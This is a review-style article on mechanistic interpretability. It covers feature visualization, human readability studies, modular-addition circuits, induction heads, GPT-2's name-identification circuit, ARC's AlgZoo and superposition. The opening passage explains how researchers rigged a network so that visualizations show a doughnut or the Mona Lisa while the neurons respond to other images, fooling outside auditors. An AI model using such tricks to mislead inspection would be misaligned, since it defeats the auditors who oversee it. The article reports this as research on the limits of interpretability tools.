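where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but anyone who visualises it will see a doughnut. The team did the same for every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the neurons display the Mona Lisa. With a different method, they made all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy at all.

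This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it mainly concerns outside auditors who receive a model from a company with something to hide. A second experiment used an unmodified InceptionV1. The researchers took the visualization for a class, such as "airplane", fed it back through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs of airplanes. On their similarity scale, two photographs from the same class score 1 and two from different classes score 0. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a synthetic airplane was about as similar to photographs of airplanes as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

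Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a fair conclusion about the neurons they tested, the class neurons in the last layer. They didn't run this comparison on curve detectors, which are in much earlier layers, so there are fewer layers in which the network could process a visualization differently from a natural image.

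They also proved that the method cannot come with a general guarantee. Suppose feature visualization works perfectly and reveals the images that give a neuron its highest activation, f_max, and its lowest, f_min. Predicting the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every other image would never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any neural network function, there is another with the same extreme images and values that behaves so differently on other images that a prediction based on the two extremes must be badly wrong for at least one of the functions.

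This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often neurons produced by training behave this way. But it is a good reason to check a visualization against other evidence, as the curve-detector study did. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to form hypotheses and something else to confirm them.

### Olah's conjecture about stronger models

InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, at least for a while. If they became harder to read instead, the work on InceptionV1 would be mostly of historical interest. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), recorded Olah's conjecture in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the post was a "pretty accurate description" of his views.

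According to the conjecture, models become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they grow more capable. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Stronger models can represent the right concepts, so they become clearer, up to about human level. Beyond that, their concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien. Olah expected that people could learn some of these too, with more and more effort.

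The evidence for the rising part was Olah's experience that stronger models tended to have clearer concepts. He found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post in its comments, found this evidence weak. He also pointed out that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to find. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to recover people's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even though other people understand those concepts easily. Filan also did not expect the manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale. In answer to such doubts, Olah wrote that many people in 2013 had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he worried that critics were moving the goalposts.

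### Nine models and 130,000 answers

Zimmermann and colleagues tested a version of the question on nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet to a model with 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers randomly selected around 84 neurons from each model.

In each trial, an online worker saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it very weakly. These examples were either real photographs or feature visualizations. The worker then had to pick which of two new photographs activates the neuron more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The team collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those answers passed all the quality checks.

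With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and the differences between models were small. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs did slightly worse. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. In the two CLIP models, neurons in later layers were easier to interpret than those in early layers. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on less data, which is one hint that larger datasets may help.

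Even the 80% overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range. The researchers repeated the test on two models, using less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. People could recognise what activates a neuron most, but had a poor idea of what it does the rest of the time. Nick Cammarata had a similar problem when he labelled images that weakly activated a curve detector, although he had far more practice.

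The experiment measures how well an untrained person can predict a single neuron's response from a few examples. If stronger models represent clearer concepts but spread them across many neurons, this test would not detect the improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume features line up with individual neurons. They did not examine weights or circuits, and no participant spent months studying a family of neurons. So the result counts against the hope that individual neurons become clearer as models grow, but it leaves Olah's claim about concepts largely untested.

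### Looking beyond single neurons

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the two-photograph task. They reran it with the strongly activating examples replaced by images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a model that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words. People could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 scored higher than this transformer in the original study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its new baseline, so small differences between models in that study mean little.

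Their replacement test also dropped the assumption about single neurons. They applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that search for features among directions, to the final layer of six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of a feature and then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 13,400 answers from 377 people. They scored each click from 0 to 100, where 50 means a spot with average activation.

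Two of the models were trained on labelled images, and the larger scored 86 and the smaller 80.3. The other four were foundation models, which are trained more broadly so that people can adapt them to many tasks. They were about the same size as the larger labelled-image model but scored lower than both: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. People also described their features less consistently. People were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they located worst, so feeling that you understand a model's features is a poor guide to whether you do.

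Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on any of three visual tasks. But with only six models, the study could detect just very strong relationships. Even a correlation of −0.77 between performance at outlining objects and the quality of people's descriptions was not significant. The data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong negative one. The study also chose its features from those that matter most for labelling ImageNet photographs, which may favour models trained on labels.

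The team suggests that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to grasp. That would fit the far end of Olah's curve, but the study also points to a more ordinary explanation, which is how local the features are. Features that respond to a small, definite region were much easier to understand than features spread across the scene, and locality tracked the click scores closely (a correlation of 0.91). DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored more than eight points above DINOv2. CLIP did as well as DINOv3 without such training, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, the readability of a vision model depends at least partly on how its designers train it, and a more capable model need not be harder to understand.

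## How completely have small networks been worked out?

Researchers have explained only small pieces of InceptionV1. A complete explanation is easier to find for a small network trained on one simple task, because there is less to explain and researchers know exactly what the network has to compute. The best-known example is a transformer that learned to add.

### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers, c. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

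The network solves the task by placing the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/113, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. With k = 14, the number 50 is 22/113 of the way round the circle, because 14 × 50 = 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. The number 80 is 103/113 of the way round. Adding the two gives 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. This is the position of 17, the remainder when 50 + 80 is divided by 113.

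The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. With w = 2πk/113, it can add two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of the separate numbers, and the attention and MLP layers combine them. The last step compares the result with each candidate answer:

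cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is a weighted sum, which a weight matrix can compute.

When a = 50, b = 80 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so for any k the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. Every other answer scores less than 1 because 113 is prime, but the margin can be tiny. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding the cosines for five frequencies, which all reach 1 together only at the right answer. The table shows the scores for 50 + 80 if all five cosines count equally (the trained network weights them slightly differently).

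| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. All but six of the 56 possible frequencies were negligible, and later parts of the network used five of those six. They then examined the matrix that converts the activations of the 512 MLP neurons into scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error of under 0.55%.

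The activations fitted the explanation too. Along those ten directions, the formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. In ablations, removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five *lowered* it by 70%. So the parts of the scores that the explanation leaves out, if anything, made the predictions worse. Replacing 433 of the neurons with short formulas, each using a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

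The explanation also helped the team understand *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to get unseen questions right long after it has mastered its training questions. This network answered nearly all the training questions correctly early on, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data. The team went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers and did not use these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, the circular algorithm gradually took over, although the loss on unseen questions barely moved. That loss dropped only when weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed the memorised answers. However, the team had to know the final frequencies to measure progress towards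 them, and could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that they showed what the MLP layer computes but not how its ReLU neurons compute it. It argues that in a closely related network, the neurons together approximate an integral, each contributing one slice of the area under a curve.

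### The same task, a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design can change how it adds. They worked modulo 59 and called the algorithm described above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines of a by those of b, which attention does well. So they trained a second transformer with fixed attention, which had to rely on its ReLU layer instead.

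This network also puts the numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around these lines look like slices. It needs absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for each answer is

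|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The Pizza algorithm fails when the midpoint is at the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, which have a different sum, so the algorithm can't tell the two pairs apart. Using several circles reduces this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

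Both transformers were perfectly accurate when intact, so the researchers had to look at their scores, not just their answers, to find the difference. When they isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. As they gradually turned attention back on, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

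The team also trained many one-layer transformers with different widths and strengths of attention. Only 34% of those that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these to future work. The cut-off for a "clean" circle was strict, so these figures probably understate how common circles are. But they show that an explanation of one network that does modular addition can leave many others unexplained.

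Other researchers think the variety is more superficial than this suggests. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped all the neurons that use the same frequency and studied the shape formed by their joint activations. They compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that one abstract algorithm covers both. Part of this disagreement is about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same algorithm. If the more abstract description is good enough for a given purpose, researchers can reuse it across many networks, which greatly reduces the work.

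Earlier analyses of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these analyses used the wrong Fourier transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which equals 17 modulo 113. Under a transform suited to multiplication, the embedding of a one-layer transformer was sparse, and the network turned out to be adding exponents on a circle. So a network can look uninterpretable because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms.

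### Induction heads

Modular addition is an artificial task, but researchers have also found a simple mechanism in networks trained on ordinary text. Suppose a text contains the made-up words "zog blick fen zog". A good guess for the next word is "blick", because "blick" followed "zog" last time. An *induction head* is an attention head that makes this kind of guess. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates it in a two-layer transformer, where it needs one head in each layer:

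1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* works at every position and copies in information about the token just before it. The residual stream at "blick" now also records that "zog" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head works at the last "zog". Its query looks for a position whose preceding token was "zog", and the key at "blick" matches. The head copies "blick" forward and raises its score as the next token.

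A single layer can't do this in the usual design, because before any attention the stream at "blick" contains nothing about its neighbour, so the query has nothing to match. The mechanism also works for sequences that never appeared in training, because it depends on the repetition rather than on the words. Researchers can therefore find induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice and seeing which heads attend to the token that came next the first time.

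Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce much of a model's *in-context learning*, its ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads appeared, but one-layer models showed no such jump. When the team changed the design so that a head's keys could combine each token with the one before it, which allows an induction head to form in a single layer, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small models, removing the induction heads also removed much of the in-context learning.

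For small models without MLP layers, this is strong causal evidence. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the timing matched, which something else developing at the same moment could explain. The researchers also identified induction heads in larger models by their behaviour on repeated text, without tracing the weights behind each one. Copying a token is a modest skill compared with learning a new task from three examples, for instance. The researchers found some induction heads that also matched looser patterns, such as a phrase and its translation, but they could not fully explain how those heads work.

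### One behaviour in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) took on the harder problem of explaining how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, identifies who is receiving something in a sentence. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the project, gave an example in *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*. A sentence mentions John and Mary going to a shop, then breaks off after "Mary gave a flower to", and GPT-2 continues with "John". This task is called indirect object identification, and a simple rule is enough for it: find the name that appears twice and give the other one.

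The model has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues found 26 that carry out this rule, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Looks back from the second "Mary" to the first and records that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | Passes information about the first "Mary" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that information to detect the repeat by a second route |
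| S-inhibition | Passes the result to the end of the sentence and steers later heads away from "Mary" |
| Name mover | Attends to "John" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of "John" |
| Backup name mover | Contributes little normally, but takes over if the name movers are missing |

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the answer, swapping in activations from other sentences along one path at a time to see which connections mattered. It then tested the circuit by keeping its 26 attention heads and replacing the output of every other head with an average over similar sentences. The reduced model kept 87% of the original margin for "John" over "Mary". If the circuit works by ruling out repeated names, mentioning John a second time should make errors more likely, and the model did become much more likely to choose the wrong name.

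Other tests were less encouraging. When the researchers removed all the name movers, which seemed to do the most important job, the margin fell by only about 5% because the backup heads took over. So a component can matter a lot in normal use even though removing it has almost no effect. The researchers also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two would still behave alike. They mostly did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two behave very differently, so the circuit was missing something.

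The researchers also left the MLP layers out of their explanation but kept them running in every test. Averaging over similar sentences also left part of the computation unexplained, because it preserved whatever those sentences had in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads distinguish between two names when the MLPs are running and the shared information is already supplied.

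Supporters of ambitious interpretability acknowledge these weaknesses. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes the circuit as very complex for such a simple behaviour and contrasts it with much smaller circuits in models that the team trained to have few connections. One commenter wrote that self-repair and negative heads had made him less optimistic about explaining models thoroughly, because they make it hard to be sure that nothing hidden overturns the explanation.

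### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, challenged the idea, suggested by the work on modular addition, that networks with a few hundred parameters should be easy to understand. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while the modular addition transformer has more than 200,000. ARC believed that it more or less fully understood a model with 32 parameters, but it had failed to understand one with 432 despite considerable effort.

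Part of the reason is that ARC has an unusually strict standard of explanation. It asks for a *mechanistic estimate*, which is a calculation of the model's accuracy from its weights instead of from trial runs. Researchers usually measure accuracy by sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the mistakes. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as close to the truth as sampling is for the same amount of computation.

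ARC uses a stricter test for full understanding, called *surprise accounting*. Each time an explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, ARC adds bits to a total. A fact with a one in eight chance of holding by luck adds three bits. ARC also adds bits for anything about the model's accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the model. This rules out explanations that are just long lists of special cases.

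The models that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The simplest handles lists of two and has ten parameters. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of several regions of possible inputs, and ARC checked the regions one by one. The checks used about 40 bits, including 22 to show that two pairs of numbers in the formulas were almost exactly equal. ARC judged that the total plausibly matched the amount of selection in training. ARC also used the analysis to predict an error rate of about one in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

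Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter model, which handles lists of three, ARC cut down the work by using approximate symmetries, much as the symmetry between curve detectors did in InceptionV1. The 432-parameter model handles lists of ten with 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC had to look for features instead. Two of the neurons, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step they approximately follow

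n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄),

where x is the new number and the right-hand sides use the old values. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The two always add up to the largest number so far. Other neurons track the largest number with one position left out. This helps with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

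ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons instead of 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The analysis relied on five neurons that have few strong connections, and most of the other eleven are more densely connected. The small errors in approximations like the one above also build up in the more complicated neurons. So ARC knew a good way to do the task and could see parts of it in the trained network, but could not calculate from the weights why that network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 90%.

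ARC invited others to try, and some readers made progress. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader described four of the neurons with a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in those neurons' activations, but the reader had not looked at ten of the other neurons. Another reader in the same discussion found that the model's activations trace a spiral over time, and that its output weights convert the position on the spiral into an answer. An ARC researcher asked that reader to use this finding to estimate the model's accuracy mechanistically, with relationships derived from the weights instead of observed in trial runs. The reader posted further analysis but no such estimate, and ARC's blog listed no solution as of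 mid-November 2026.

ARC's own later progress was on a different problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method tracks how the activations are distributed from layer to layer without running the network on any input. It first approximates each layer's activations with a bell curve, then adds corrections. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But training can create intricate structure that these corrections miss. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

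ARC's test also differs from what most people mean by understanding. *Competing with sampling* contrasts ARC's aim of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research looks for. An estimate could pass the test even if no person could follow it, and a person might have a good idea of how the 432-parameter model works but still be unable to calculate its accuracy. Researchers could therefore fail the test and still know enough for many purposes. Failing is a serious problem, though, for anyone who wants an explanation of a large language model to guarantee that nothing important is missing.

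ARC's executive director separates two of the senses of "tractable" in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which would make interpretability possible in principle. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation would take little more work than training the network did. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

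## Why might language models be harder than image models?

Researchers understood the curve circuit in InceptionV1 well enough to rebuild it by hand, but their account of how GPT-2 small chooses between the names John and Mary still has gaps. If language itself or the transformer explains this difference, success with image models is weak evidence about language models. Language models could be harder because words are discrete, attention moves information along different routes in each text, and language has no counterpart to rotation. They also store an enormous number of facts, pack their features into overlapping directions, and seem to compensate when researchers remove a component. Some of these obstacles have turned out smaller than they looked. The most serious is the overlap between features, called superposition.

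### Words, routes and facts

Feature visualization nudges each pixel of an image to raise a neuron's activation. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to do the same with BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and it worked less well than they had hoped. A pixel can change from green to red in small steps, but no series of words leads gradually from "green" to "red". A researcher can instead nudge the embedding of "green", which is a list of numbers, but the result usually won't match any word.

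Other methods have partly got around this. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) treats each word as an adjustable mixture of words during the search. It found short phrases that activated the target neurons more strongly than those from a simple search through a collection of texts. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) looks for fluent prompts that strongly activate a single neuron or any chosen direction. So discreteness makes one tool, feature visualization, harder to use, and that tool can mislead in image models too. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah compared feature visualizations to variable names, which are handy labels, and the weights to the program itself.

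Attention causes a different difficulty. In a convolutional network, the weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is the same in every picture. In a transformer, an attention head's output at position t is

output(t) = Σₛ A(t, s) · W h(s),

where h(s) is the residual stream at position s and the fixed matrix W determines what the head copies. The attention weight A(t, s) depends on the text, so a connection between two positions can be strong in one sentence and absent in the next. But the head computes A from fixed weights too, and researchers can sometimes state the rule. An induction head attends to whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token, even in random text. Attention therefore gives researchers a second thing to explain about each head, but it does not make the head inexplicable.

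The residual stream also multiplies the possible connections, because any component can use what any earlier layer added. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 66 pairs of layers could be connected directly, compared with 11 if each layer took input only from the one before.

Rotational symmetry cut the explanation the curve circuit needed by a factor of about 50. Text has no rotational symmetry, but the features of a language model may still form families. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) points to neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 1,000 tokens in 20 languages, a rule with two variables could describe all 20,000. Olah expects more such structure to appear once researchers can undo superposition, though most of his examples come from image models.

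Facts are harder to summarise than algorithms. One formula describes how the modular addition network handles 12,769 pairs of numbers, but no formula yields the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball. A complete explanation of a language model would have to include every fact the model has learned. It would be very long, but it could still be easy to follow, just as a person can understand how a database works without memorising its entries. Transformers may make this easier by partly separating fact retrieval from other processing. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly moves and combines information from different positions, while MLP layers often retrieve facts.

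The number of facts also matters because most of them are rarely needed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers, who are presumably mentioned far less than once in a million tokens. A neuron that represented only one such person would be inactive almost all the time.

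### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. In the residual stream, which has no neurons, it means storing more features than the stream has entries. A small example has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Give the features directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

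w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer stores

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃.

To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so

read-out of feature 1 = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2,

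and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Strengths (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Read-outs | Read-outs after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the false negative read-outs and recovers the feature perfectly. When two are fully active, ReLU still removes the false read-out for the third but cannot restore the other two to full strength. If one of the two is half as strong, its read-out falls to zero. When all three are active, the directions cancel, and no later layer can distinguish this from an input with no features. A bias of +0.5 before the ReLU would correct the case with two features at full strength, but it would also produce a read-out of 0.5 for every feature when none is active.

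How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for giving two features a dimension each and always outputting zero for the third. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's error rises to 0.56, and dropping the third feature is slightly better at 0.5.

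Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions that barely overlap. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in it typically have a dot product of about 0.009, positive or negative. One active feature therefore hardly disturbs the others. If 100 are active at once, their combined interference with an unrelated feature's read-out is typically about 0.09, which a slightly negative bias and a ReLU can often remove.

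### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features, x, into fewer numbers, h, and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Each feature was zero with a set probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

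In one experiment, networks had to store 20 features in five dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the five most important, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, beginning with pairs that shared a dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. Networks without the ReLU did not use superposition at any sparsity.

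The change from one arrangement to another was often abrupt. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, many features settled into pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. The team measured how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle above, D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 for each feature.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. The team trained networks to output the absolute values of 100 features using only 40 neurons. An absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, so 40 would be enough for 20 features. With sparse inputs, the networks represented more features than they had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. In some neurons, one main feature accounted for the strongest activations and other features accounted for weaker ones. Researchers had already noticed this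 pattern in real language models.

In another experiment, features that never occurred together tended to share directions, because their interference did little harm. This is consistent with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

The team could check this because they had invented the features. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models, and Olah reports much more superposition in transformers than in vision models. The theory offers a possible explanation, since many features of text are very rare. The team thought that superposition probably occurs in real networks, but was much less sure that the neat shapes do.

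### Refinements to the theory

Superposition depends partly on training choices, as well as on how rare the features are. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tended to be better represented, but changing the weight decay also changed the amount of superposition.

The assumption that each feature has its own direction may also be too simple. Barez and colleagues note that models represent some concepts along curved surfaces. The modular addition network, for example, places 113 numbers on a few circles. A researcher who looked for 113 separate directions would miss the arrangement that makes the network understandable.

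Even if we found the right features, the weights between them would still be hard to interpret. In the triangle, the read-out of feature 1 includes −x₂/2, which looks like a connection from feature 2 to feature 1 but is only a side effect of storing both features in too little space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest that such interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one text at a time.

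In pairs of toy networks trained from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed between the two networks, while the interference weights mostly did not. Ignoring small weights would not remove all the interference, because some interference weights are as large as useful ones. A researcher could remove each weight in turn and measure the effect on the loss, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. With ten million features in each layer, two layers have 100 trillion possible connections. Some rules of thumb that need less computation gave promising results, but only in toy networks.

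These difficulties are more likely to make interpretability impractical than impossible in principle. The toy networks still contain the features, and penalizing activations removes superposition altogether, with some loss of accuracy. That loss could be large for a language model, because superposition lets it behave like a much bigger network. Elhage and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token, might need less superposition. Researchers can also train a model as usual and then search for its feature directions, for example with sparse autoencoders. The search has to be nearly complete only for some purposes, such as showing that a model has no dangerous feature.

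### When other components compensate

Ablation can understate a component's importance when other components take over its role, as backup heads did for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three main name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

This kind of compensation, called *self-repair*, occurs in more than one kind of sentence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. When they removed middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers who discovered the backup heads had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the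 compensation, but Google DeepMind had trained this model without it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single heads from several kinds of model. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next.

Some of the difficulty has mundane causes. Attention weights add up to 1, so removing one source of information shifts attention to the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher blocks either of the first two positions, the other takes all the attention and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher blocks both.

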